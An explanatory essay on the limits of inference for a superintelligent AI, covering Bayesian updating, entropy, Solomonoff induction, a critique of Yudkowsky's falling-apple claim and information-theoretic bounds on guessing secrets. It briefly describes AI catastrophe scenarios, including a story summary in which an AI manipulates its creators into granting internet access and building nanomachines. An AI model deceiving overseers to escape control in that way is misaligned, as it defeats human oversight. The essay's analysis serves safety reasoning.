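# Can a superintelligent AI know what its data do not contain? The limits of inference

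## In what ways can a mind know something it was never told?

A mind can learn something it was never told by inferring it from what it already knows. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, and a mathematician infers a theorem from axioms. People who write about advanced AI disagree about how much a far more capable mind could infer. Some expect it to work out laws of nature from very little evidence and to discover most of what people try to keep secret. Others reply that no amount of intelligence can extract information that the evidence does not contain.

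Discussions of this question are usually about a superintelligence, a mind far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still bound by the laws of physics. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a stronger version, which has arbitrarily great cognitive ability, computing power and memory but is still subject to physical law. Any limit on that mind also applies to every weaker one. Because a superintelligence is bound by physics, it must get its information through some physical channel and use time and energy to think.

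Many accounts of AI catastrophe depend on a system working out things that people kept from it, such as a password or how a particular guard would respond to a particular lie. Withholding data from a dangerous system is a useful protection only if the system cannot infer such facts by reasoning.

### Three questions for the same mind

Suppose someone asks a superintelligence three questions whose answers nobody has told it. What is the trillionth decimal digit of pi? What is the native language of the stranger who wrote this page of English? Did a coin just tossed in a sealed room land heads or tails, if no light, sound or report from the room reaches the superintelligence?

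The digit is 2. Numberworld's *Pi*, a page of record computations, lists the digits at that place and a time of 12 days and 9 hours for Shigeru Kondo's 2010 computation of a trillion digits, on a computer with two server processors. Kondo got the digit without having to observe anything in the outside world. One method, described in a Science News report on an earlier computation, needs only the series arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − … and the identity π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239). Adding more terms gives more digits. Such a fact is *derivable*, meaning that what the mind already has fully determines it, so enough computation would reveal it.

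No such recipe leads from a page of English to the writer's native language, but the page does carry traces of it. For example, speakers of languages without articles tend to use fewer of them in English. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can use such traces. They took 900 essays, averaging 348 words, by speakers of nine languages, and masked names, places, nationalities and foreign words. They then gave each essay nine alternative openings, each attributing it to a speaker of a different language, and measured how probable the model found the essay's words after each one. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, the opening that made the essay most probable named the right language 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. The model may have seen those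 essays in training, because they belong to a well-known benchmark. A second set of shorter texts, which was not public when the model was released, gives a more reliable result of 92.0 percent. Having a list of nine candidates makes the task easier than the stranger's case, but Zhang and Salle (2023) had shown in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could name a native language without a list.

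The stranger's language is *correlated* with the evidence. The page makes some answers more likely than others, perhaps overwhelmingly, but it doesn't make any of them certain. A Turkish speaker could have written that essay, but there is a small chance that an Italian did.

The result of the coin toss is *independent* of the mind's evidence, which means the evidence makes neither heads nor tails more likely. Even a century of thought would leave the odds at 50-50. The coin has already landed, and physics may have fixed the result in advance, but the mind lacks the facts about the toss that it would need to work out the result.

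The phrase "not in the data" can describe all of these. A system's training text may not contain the trillionth digit of pi, the stranger's native language, or the result of the coin toss. In much of the dispute over superintelligence, each side generalises from its favourite case. People thinking of the coin correctly say that intelligence cannot make up for missing information, and people thinking of theorems correctly reply that people keep discovering things that no book contained. But it is a mistake to infer an AI system's chances of producing a randomly chosen code from its success in mathematics, or to conclude from the coin that a system can learn nothing about a person beyond what that person chose to state.

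Whether a fact can be inferred also depends as much on the evidence as on the fact, and it can change. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to recognise eight groups of authors, including American and British ones, from the abstracts of scientific papers. Their better classifier was right 73 percent of the time on papers from 2015 or earlier, but 63 percent of the time on papers from 2023 to 2025. They suspect that writing tools caused the drop, first translation software and then chatbots, although their group labels are themselves estimates from authors' names and affiliations. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the older abstracts, and the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed groups and wrongly named ones, fell from 0.73 to 0.46. Enough rewriting would bring an author's native language closer to being as hard to infer as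 a coin toss, at least for a reader who has only the rewritten text.

### The third sibling

In the forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a computer scientist who posts as OneManyNone imagines telling a superintelligence only that the author has three siblings, the first male and the second female, then asking whether the third is male or female. OneManyNone argues that even the most brilliant mind conceivable could only answer 50-50, because the statement leaves that out. With access to the family photographs on the author's Facebook page, the same mind might well work it out.

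(Strictly, even 50-50 leans on background knowledge. Births run at about 105 boys to 100 girls, so a mind that had read some demography would put "male" at 51 percent.)

What the photographs do to the answer is a matter of arithmetic. The *prior* is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before taking in a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

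$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is the prior for hypothesis H, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if H is true, P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior.

Suppose the only photograph is blurred and shows little except that the third sibling has long hair. Suppose also that 80 percent of sisters and 10 percent of brothers in such pictures have long hair. Among 100 families like this one, if the third sibling is a sister in 50 and a brother in 50, then 40 of the sisters and 5 of the brothers have long hair. Sisters therefore make up 40 of the 45 long-haired siblings, so the posterior probability that the sibling is female is 40/45, or about 89 percent. A sharp photograph with a caption would raise it close to 100 percent.

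A better mind may have more accurate figures for how brothers and sisters wear their hair, or notice a detail in the background that everyone else missed. But given the same prior, evidence and figures, a competent student and a superintelligence applying the rule will both get 89 percent.

Pieces of evidence can also settle a question together when none of them does so alone. If the post had no photograph but added that the number of sisters is even, the third sibling would have to be a sister, because the first two are a brother and a sister. Either statement alone would leave the odds at 50-50. So a person who searches a text line by line for the sentence that reveals a fact may find nothing, even though the text as a whole determines it.

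Philosophers agree much less about where priors should come from than about how to revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Bayes' rule alone does not determine whether she should now be more confident that the next one will be black. Under some consistent priors her confidence rises, and under others it stays the same or falls. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior, while objective Bayesians want priors that also avoid bias, roughly by spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to. This matters for the dispute about AI because two faultless reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same data, so a question about what some data "imply" is often incomplete until someone specifies the prior.

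The test set in the native-language experiment held equal numbers of essays from each language, so every language had the same prior probability. With equal priors, the language that makes the essay most probable also has the highest posterior probability. An investigator with an anonymous letter and a short list of suspects would not have equal priors.

### Bits and entropy

Uncertainty has a unit. A *bit* is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds, so news of how the coin landed is worth one bit. More generally, learning that something with probability p has happened brings log₂(1/p) bits: very little for an event that was nearly certain, a lot for a surprise. *Entropy* is the average of this over all the possible outcomes, and so measures the average uncertainty about a quantity:

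$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The third sibling's sex starts with an entropy of one bit, or 0.9996 bits for the demographer. After the long-haired photograph, the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9, and about 0.50 bits remain. If the photograph had shown short hair, 0.68 bits would have remained. Averaged over both outcomes, the photograph removes about 0.40 bits, which is called the mutual information between the photograph and the sibling's sex.

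The same calculation applies to the stranger. Nine equally likely languages carry 3.17 bits of uncertainty, and a method that is right 96 percent of the time leaves at most about 0.36 bits on average. But a reasoner may not extract all the available information. Uluslu and colleagues tested a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same essays in two ways. When they asked it to name the writer's language, it was right only about half as often as when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the essay under each candidate language. The direct question therefore left a good part of the usable information unused.

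For the coin the entropy is one bit before the mind starts thinking and one bit when it stops.

### Logical omniscience

The trillionth digit of pi fits this scheme badly. To someone who has not computed it, the ten possible digits look equally likely, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. But the digit follows from the definition of pi. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what the reasoner is certain of, so it gives the digit an entropy of zero even before the reasoner computes it.

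This rests on an idealisation called *logical omniscience*, in which a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows, including, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* points out, every theorem of logic. Philosophers have long complained that nobody reasons like this. The statistician Leonard Savage put the complaint as a puzzle, with which the philosopher Ian Hacking opens a paper on the subject: to comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must first compute that digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. The assumption is hard to remove because a set of probabilities can satisfy both the usual consistency rules and Bayes' theorem only if the reasoner is logically omniscient, an observation that *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) traces to work from 1950.

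No physical machine can know everything that follows from what it has been told. Even a short list of axioms has infinitely many consequences, while a machine has finite memory and completes finitely many steps in any finite time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these consequences as a tree that outgrows any container. It also notes that for any theory rich enough to include ordinary arithmetic, no computable assignment of probabilities is fully consistent with the theory, so even a bigger computer running a better program would fall short.

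A superintelligence therefore has mathematical uncertainty like everyone else, but about harder questions. Halpern's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to describe such a reasoner. One is algorithmic knowledge, in which a machine knows what its own procedures can work out. Garrabrant and colleagues show how a program can assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improve them as it computes.

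OneManyNone's post calls everything that follows from a body of data the "maximum inference", and argues that a real system will reach only a small part of it in any reasonable time. One commenter agreed that such limits exist but thought them surprisingly high compared with the speed at which humans and other animals learn. They disagree about how much computation inference takes, and neither answer would improve anyone's chances of guessing the coin correctly.

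For pi, we know at least roughly how much computation is needed. Yee's home page for *y-cruncher*, the program that has set many of the records, still listed 314 trillion digits as the record in October 2026, after a run of 110 days on a 384-core server. The quadrillionth decimal digit lies beyond that run, but the definition of pi fixes it just as it fixes the first. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), it is unknown whether anyone can guess the *n*-th digit better than chance in time that grows more slowly than *n*. If nobody can, some digits are so remote that no computer in the observable universe could compute them. A superintelligence that knows the definition of pi would then have no better than a one-in-ten chance of guessing such a digit.

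## How much could be learned from three frames of a falling apple?

In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published a short story, *That Alien Message*. People have argued ever since about one sentence in it, which describes a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, timed so that the sequence looks regular only from Earth. Over about a month and a half, the changes add up to 4,194,304 bits. Scientists notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next group and the one 512 places later, so they arrange the groups in a 512-by-256 grid. After years of work, one of their two leading theories is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years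 later and is consistent with small movements of those objects. The third, after ten more years, shows how the movements change, and the physicists have to revise their laws. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

The humans turn out to be the AI. They live in a simulation, and the senders of the message are outside it and think slowly and not very well. The humans study the senders' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and have a stranger mix the ingredients for nanomachines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

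Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He then claims that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He claims only that it would be directly considering the theory by then, not that it would believe it, and says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

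He also concedes some limits. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. (A bit whose value had only a 1 percent chance of occurring can rule out 99 percent of the probability, but averaged over both possible values, such a bit conveys only 0.08 bits of information.) A redundant message cannot convey more than its compressed version. And a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has zero correlation across the worlds that the mind considers probable. "Correlation" here has to mean any statistical dependence, because two quantities can be related even if their correlation in the statistician's narrower sense is zero.

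Yudkowsky complains that when people hear "there is a limit", they assume the limit is near human performance. He uses a piece of mathematics called Solomonoff induction to show how far above human performance he thinks it is.

### Weighing every possible program

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It offers an answer to where priors should come from, which Bayes' rule leaves open. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis consistent with the data and to Occam's razor, which favours the simplest of them.

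The method treats all the data as one long string of bits. For the webcam, the string would list the colour of every pixel, frame after frame. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could print such a string. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. Making a program one bit longer therefore halves its weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them, and the remaining programs predict the next bit in proportion to their weights. The total weight behind a string x is

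$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the machine that runs the programs, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum covers the minimal programs whose output begins with x.

Suppose the data so far are 101010. A 12-bit program prints alternating 1s and 0s forever, and a 20-bit program prints these six digits and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight, so together they give odds of 256 to 1 that the next digit is 1. If the next digit is 0, the shorter program is ruled out, regardless of its initial weight.

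Solomonoff also proved that the method learns quickly. If some computable process generates the data, the method's expected squared errors over all the predictions it will ever make add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest description of that process. Hutter and colleagues call the method, in some sense, the perfect prediction algorithm, "if only it were computable".

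No machine can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. A computer can only approximate the weights from below. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that goes further. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, so its pattern is computable, but the predictor will never learn it. A superintelligence made of physical parts would presumably be such a predictor. It could approximate Solomonoff's ideal much better than any human does, but it would never learn some patterns.

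### Considering a theory without believing it

For the ideal method, Yudkowsky's claim is true before the first frame, because every computable hypothesis has some weight from the start. These hypotheses include a computable version of general relativity, Newton's theory, and endless variations on both. Shorter theories start with more weight, and the laws of physics are short. A person may need years at university to understand a differential equation that takes only a few lines of code.

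A theory can also stay on the list easily, since it only has to avoid contradicting the data, but becoming probable is much harder. Suppose the shortest program based on general relativity is 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) longer than the shortest one based on Newton's law. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so if both make the observed pixels equally probable, the Newtonian program has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the weight. To reach equal weight, the longer program would have to make those pixels 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the Newtonian program does.

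Nobody knows the difference in length between Newton's law and general relativity when each is written as a program. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, but their symbols stand for measures of curvature that also need defining. Newton's law looks shorter partly because it assumes flat space. The difference also depends on which machine runs the programs, and general relativity might be shorter on a machine with built-in instructions for curvature.

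*Solomonoff induction*, Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue between a sceptical computer scientist and an enthusiast for the method, addresses this problem. The sceptic designs a machine on which a sensible rule takes 200 bits to write, but a single bit is enough for the foolish theory that the next digit is always 99 percent likely to be a 1. The enthusiast replies that if the real digits are half 1s and half 0s, the foolish theory loses on average more than two bits' worth of probability with each digit, so the sensible rule overtakes it in fewer than 100 digits.

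That reply works when the theories predict different data. If two theories predict the same pixels, the odds between them stay where the prior put them, so no number of frames will correct a bad choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines averaging over machines instead of choosing one. The resulting priors belong to the same class as before, so averaging does not by itself identify a neutral prior. Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction provides a foundation for Occam's razor, and econometricians distrust simple models for other reasons.

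The number of bits in a video can also overstate how much it reveals about physics. In the Arbital dialogue, a camera records 1920 by 1080 pixels with 32 bits of colour for each, so three frames hold about 25 megabytes. That is thousands of times more than the few kilobytes the dialogue estimates for the laws of physics, but nearly all of it describes the apple's skin, the background and the noise in the sensor, which a successful program must also account for. The dialogue compares this to a library of all possible books. A very short program can print the whole library, but a program that prints only one book must contain enough information to pick it out. Similarly, a program that simulates a universe must also specify where the camera is in it.

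Solomonoff's guarantee is also weak for such a short video. The dialogue estimates that a human infant's inborn wiring might amount to a 75-megabyte program. Such a program can outpredict Solomonoff induction by at most 75 megabytes in total. One second of video at 60 frames holds about 500 megabytes, so by then Solomonoff induction should predict most new pixels at least as well as the infant does. Three frames hold only about 25 megabytes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will match an infant over that span.

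### What the apple's positions reveal

Take a webcam that records 30 frames a second and call the apple's heights in the three frames y₁, y₂ and y₃. The apple moves y₂ − y₁ in the first interval and y₃ − y₂ in the second. The difference between those movements, y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁, is the second difference. For an object with constant acceleration g and a time Δt between frames, its size is

$$g\,(\Delta t)^2 = 9.81 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^2 \approx 0.011 \text{ metres}$$

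or about 1.1 centimetres. If the picture is 1080 pixels tall and covers two metres, each pixel spans 1.85 millimetres and the second difference is about six pixels. Any competent program could measure that.

The mind sees 1.1 centimetres only as six pixels. Nothing in the image gives a length in metres or the time between frames in seconds. At best, the mind could use the apple as a ruler and conclude that the speed changes by about a fifth of an apple's width per frame, every frame.

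The positions alone don't even show that the acceleration is constant. Any three positions can be fitted exactly by choosing the right starting height, starting speed and constant acceleration. Testing whether the acceleration is constant would require a fourth frame, unless motion blur in the three frames also gave the apple's speed.

A single apple also provides no evidence about the effect of mass, because there is no heavier or lighter object for comparison. It provides practically none about the effect of distance. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, but one metre is tiny compared with the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres. The table shows how much several effects would change the second difference for a small apple, six centimetres wide.

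| Effect | Change in metres | Change in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity itself | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 6 |
| Air drag, after a fall of one metre | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Weaker gravity one metre higher up | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 millionths |
| General relativity's correction to Newton | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 4 billionths |

The last row follows from the ratio GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The ratio is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one part in a billion, and the resulting shift is less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Even a perfect camera would not help much, because over such a short fall the correction looks like a slightly stronger pull, and the mind doesn't know how strong the pull should be.

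So the apple's motion carries essentially no information about whether Newton or Einstein was right, and watching it fall should not change the odds the mind gives the two theories. This is the limit Yudkowsky conceded for a bit that has zero correlation with the quantity in question.

### A physicist's objections

The most detailed critique came in April 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He takes the passage to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newtonian gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. He acknowledges other readings, including one in which the superintelligence merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics.

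He grants that the first few images would teach a blank mind a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, points near its centre would move farther across the image than points near its edge, and patterns would vanish on one side while new ones appeared on the other. From this the mind could work out that the apple was a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would let it work out acceleration. After that, each new frame would quickly become less informative. He asks what frame 21 would add to the first 20, or frame 2001 to the first 2000. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than one from a Game Boy camera.

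He also lists rival explanations for the fall. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might have a hidden property like electric charge, or accelerating might simply be what objects do when nothing stops them. All of these fit the three frames. (The spaceship is an awkward rival to rule out, since the likeness between gravity and acceleration was one of Einstein's own starting points.)

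Two apples would make things worse. They would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. titotal calculates how weak the attraction is for two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, but he makes a slip. The force is

$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

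Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times his figure of 2 × 10⁻¹². With nothing else acting on them, the apples would collide after about 29 hours instead of his five days, and each would move about 13 hydrogen-atom widths in ten seconds instead of one. His point still holds, because the attraction between them remains tiny. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times the attraction, and each apple would move less than a thousandth of an atom's width between the first and third frames.

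More video of the same kind might not help either, because the air flowing around two apples side by side could push them together, and the mind doesn't know what air is. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody performs an experiment like that by accident. A picture of a bent blade of grass also reveals too little, because the bend depends on the blade's weight relative to its stiffness, so the picture can't determine either one. Relativity makes no visible difference to the bend.

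titotal then reveals that the apple and the grass in his own illustrations are computer graphics, and that the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that confidently deduced either theory from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them. This is a good argument against treating the laws as derivable from the images. It does less damage to the claim that the mind would consider them, since a reasoner can consider a law that turns out to be false.

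His weakest argument is that Occam's razor counts against Newton's explanation because it requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture. Solomonoff's version of the razor penalises long programs, and making an object enormous takes very few bits. The Arbital dialogue describes people who once used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that faint smudges in the sky were other galaxies, because it would mean so many more stars. Their mistake was to count objects instead of kinds of object. An off-screen planet adds little to the program's length for the same reason. The inverse-square law isn't arbitrary either, since an influence that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space weakens with the square of the distance. But a rule that things accelerate downwards is still shorter than Newton's explanation, and it predicts the three frames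 just as well.

### How much physics is in the light?

A better argument from Yudkowsky's defenders is that a video contains much more than the apple's position. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader spent five minutes listing what an AI could learn from a video of a falling rock. The list includes the atmosphere's density, from slight changes in the rock's acceleration; the planet's make-up, from the rock's appearance; the camera's design, from lens flare; and the light source's composition, from its spectrum.

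A later commenter, a self-described undergraduate, sketched a route to modern physics. Kinematics would lead to thermodynamics, and thermodynamics to the failed prediction about hot objects that first pointed physicists towards quantum theory. Electromagnetism would follow from guesses about symmetry, with the blue of the sky as a further clue, and relativity could come from combining these. This is the most promising way to reach relativity from a video, because the physics of light gives a reason to doubt Newton's gravity that the apple's fall can't provide. The commenter thought the hardest parts would be working out what the objects are made of and the values of the constants of nature.

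Other readers pointed out that a webcam discards much of this information. It records only three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and countless different spectra produce the same three numbers. The resolution may also be too low to measure air resistance. In the three-frame case, drag shifts the second difference of the apple's positions by about a tenth of a pixel, and the mind could not distinguish that shift from the effect of slightly weaker gravity. Someone who has never seen a mineral would also have to calculate from first principles what minerals look like.

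Hindsight is also a problem, because the people tracing these routes already know where they lead. A critic complained that the list took a great deal of knowledge for granted. The list's author replied that with a long enough video the AI would not need any, because in principle it could try every possible body of knowledge and see which explained the video best. He added that in practice nobody has that much computing power. The humans in the story also had prior knowledge because, as another commenter noted, they had grown up in their own world, with things to see and handle, before the first star flickered.

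A more ambitious argument starts from the fact that somebody took the picture. Most conceivable laws of physics would presumably not produce apples, cameras or anyone to use them, so the image's existence is evidence about the laws. This is sound in principle, and it applies even if the image is computer graphics, because its makers must also live in a world whose laws allow them to exist. But to use the argument, a mind would have to calculate which laws give rise to chemistry and life. The result might also favour quantum mechanics without favouring general relativity, since a world with quantum chemistry and Newtonian gravity seems able to contain apples too.

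One early reader proposed testing this by giving a computable approximation of Solomonoff induction three frames of a ball and examining the output. The reply was that an AI capable of passing would already be either lethal or proven safe. Researchers have since found safer ways to test whether AI systems can rediscover physics.

### Which version of the claim survives

Yudkowsky's sentence is true if considering a theory means having written it down and not yet ruled it out. A mind with the equivalent of decades to think between frames could invent curved geometries, as Bernhard Riemann did before Einstein needed them, and could list general relativity among the laws that a falling apple does not contradict. But the apple would have contributed almost nothing, because the mind could have made the same list without seeing it.

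The apple's motion over three frames would not make general relativity probable, or even improve its odds against Newton's theory, so the sentence is wrong about the motion if it means either. Light might in principle improve those odds, but nobody has shown that three webcam frames hold enough of the right information. titotal is also right that Newtonian gravity would not be the most probable explanation, because a plain downward acceleration explains the same pixels with a shorter program.

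Yudkowsky's wider point, that people use their evidence very inefficiently, doesn't depend on general relativity. Even titotal expects a superintelligence to infer solid objects, a third dimension and changing speeds from three images with no prior knowledge. He also thinks an AI could reach the known laws of physics far faster than humanity did, given the same experimental results, and he notes that any real system would have more data than this hypothetical one. An AI with internet access, for example, could learn general relativity from a textbook.

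## What does information theory rule out for every mind?

Any estimate of how much physics a video holds is open to argument, because nobody can list everything a superintelligence might notice in it. Information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information, sets limits that don't depend on such a list. They hold for every method of reasoning, including those not yet invented. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call theorems that establish such limits "algorithm-independent impossibility results".

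The American mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory with a paper on communication in 1948 and published another on secret codes a year later. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) says that Shannon worked on codes before he developed the theory, although he published them in the opposite order. Both papers grew out of a confidential report on cryptography that Shannon wrote in 1945.

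### Thinking adds no information

The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the number of bits by which observing one reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains after someone observes Y. The difference, H(X) − H(X | Y), is the mutual information between X and Y. For the third sibling's photograph, it was 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, as with the coin in the sealed room and everything outside the room. If Y fully determines X, then H(X | Y) is zero and Y holds all the information there is about X.

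Now let X be a secret, let Y be everything a mind has to go on, and let Z be whatever it concludes after thinking. The mind computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with some coin tosses that have nothing to do with X. The *data processing inequality* states that Z then holds no more information about X than Y does:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

The proof takes two steps:

$$H(X \mid Z) \;\ge\; H(X \mid Y, Z) \;=\; H(X \mid Y)$$

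The equality holds because a person who has Y could compute Z themselves, so they learn nothing more about X from seeing it. The inequality holds because taking Y away from someone who has both cannot make them less uncertain on average. A single surprising clue can leave a detective less sure than before, but clues cannot increase the detective's uncertainty when averaged over everything they might have shown. So at least as much uncertainty about X remains after seeing Z as after seeing Y, and subtracting each remaining uncertainty from H(X) gives the result.

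Suppose a camera blurs a number plate so badly that an 8 and a B look identical. A program that sharpens pictures might correctly print an 8 because it has learned that plates in that country never have a letter in that position. This doesn't break the rule, because everything the program learned in training counts as part of Y. If the country uses both characters there equally often, the program can still print a crisp 8, but it will be wrong half the time. *Quantum information theory* describes lost information as "gone forever".

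The data processing inequality also applies to quantum computers. Beaudry and Renner (2011), in *An intuitive proof of the data processing inequality*, give a short proof that no local physical operation can increase the information content of a quantum system. Thinking inside a sealed room is such an operation, whatever hardware is used.

Thinking can lose information, though, and usually does, as the smaller Llama model did when it had to name a writer's native language outright.

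### The chance of a correct guess

A separate bound limits the probability that an intruder opens a safe on the first guess, which a number of bits doesn't give directly. If the intruder's evidence can take at most 2ᵇ different values, the chance that the first guess is correct is at most 2ᵇ times the prior probability of the most likely answer.

To prove it, write g(y) for the guess that the mind makes when the evidence is y. The mind succeeds if the evidence turns out to be y and the secret turns out to be g(y), for some y. The chance of both happening is no greater than the chance that the secret is g(y), which is no greater than the prior probability of the likeliest secret. Adding up at most 2ᵇ such terms gives

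$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_y P(X = g(y),\, Y = y) \;\le\; \sum_y P(X = g(y)) \;\le\; 2^b \max_x P(X = x)$$

Choosing among several guesses at random does not help, because the result is only an average of strategies that each obey the bound.

In *Fuzzy Extractors*, a study of how to turn fingerprints and other imprecise measurements into secret keys, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) prove a more general version. They measure a secret by its *min-entropy*, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of its most likely value, because an attacker's best strategy is to guess that value. On a suitable average, b bits of evidence can lower the min-entropy by at most b bits.

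Suppose 20 bits of a random 60-bit secret leak. Each possible secret has a prior probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, so the chance of a correct first guess is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. If the leak is the first 20 bits, 2⁴⁰ equally likely candidates remain, and a superintelligence has the same chance of guessing correctly as a person who picks one at random.

More guesses raise the chance of success, but *m* guesses multiply the bound by at most *m*. A lock that shuts permanently after ten attempts would keep the chance below one in 100 billion. If the lock accepted a million attempts a second, with no limit on the total, a machine could try all the remaining candidates in about 13 days.

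This bound holds only if all the evidence is counted. If a guard might speak or stay silent, his silence is one of two possible values and can convey one bit. An encrypted file that lets a mind test its guesses in private is also evidence, and it may contain enough information to determine the secret.

### Fano's inequality

Another theorem, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, links the chance of error to the average uncertainty that remains. In words, if the evidence leaves a lot of uncertainty about which of *n* possibilities is true, every method of guessing must often be wrong. In symbols,

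$$H(X \mid Y) \;\le\; h(P_e) + P_e \log_2 (n-1)$$

where Pₑ is the probability of a wrong guess, and h(Pₑ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with that probability.

This follows from counting the bits needed to correct the mind's guess. Someone who knows the secret first says whether the guess is right, which takes h(Pₑ) bits on average. If it is wrong, they also name the true one among the other n − 1 possibilities, which takes at most log₂(n − 1) more bits. The mind then has no uncertainty left, so the correction must have supplied at least the H(X | Y) bits that were missing.

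With an error probability of 0.04, the right-hand side of this inequality is 0.24 + 0.04 × 3, which gives the limit of 0.36 bits for the nine-language test. Statisticians more often use the inequality in the other direction, to show that a given amount of data is too little for any analysis to be reliable. Scarlett and Cevher apply it to group testing, in which a laboratory looks for a few infected people by testing pooled samples. For problems where an approximate answer is good enough, *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) gives a version that limits the probability that an estimate is within a chosen distance of the truth.

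Since h(Pₑ) is never more than one bit, the inequality also gives a simpler bound:

$$P_e \;\ge\; \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2 n}$$

This bound is very weak for secrets. When 40 of 60 random bits are still unknown, it guarantees only an error rate of at least 39/60, or 65 percent. The mind will actually succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith explained in 2009 why no general formula of this kind can do much better. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces his argument, which compares two programs that handle a 60-bit secret. The first prints the last 20 bits. The second prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of three, and otherwise prints 1. On average they leak almost the same amount, 20 bits and 20.4 bits. But the second program reveals the whole secret a third of the time, while the first leaves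 a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing it. A bound based only on the average has to cover both programs.

The number of possible outputs does distinguish the two programs. Smith shows that if a program uses no randomness and all secrets are equally likely, the chance of a correct guess is exactly the number of possible outputs divided by the number of possible secrets. The first program has 2²⁰ outputs and the second has about 2⁶⁰/3. So an average leak of only 20 bits could be harmless or disastrous.

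### A cipher that no mind can break

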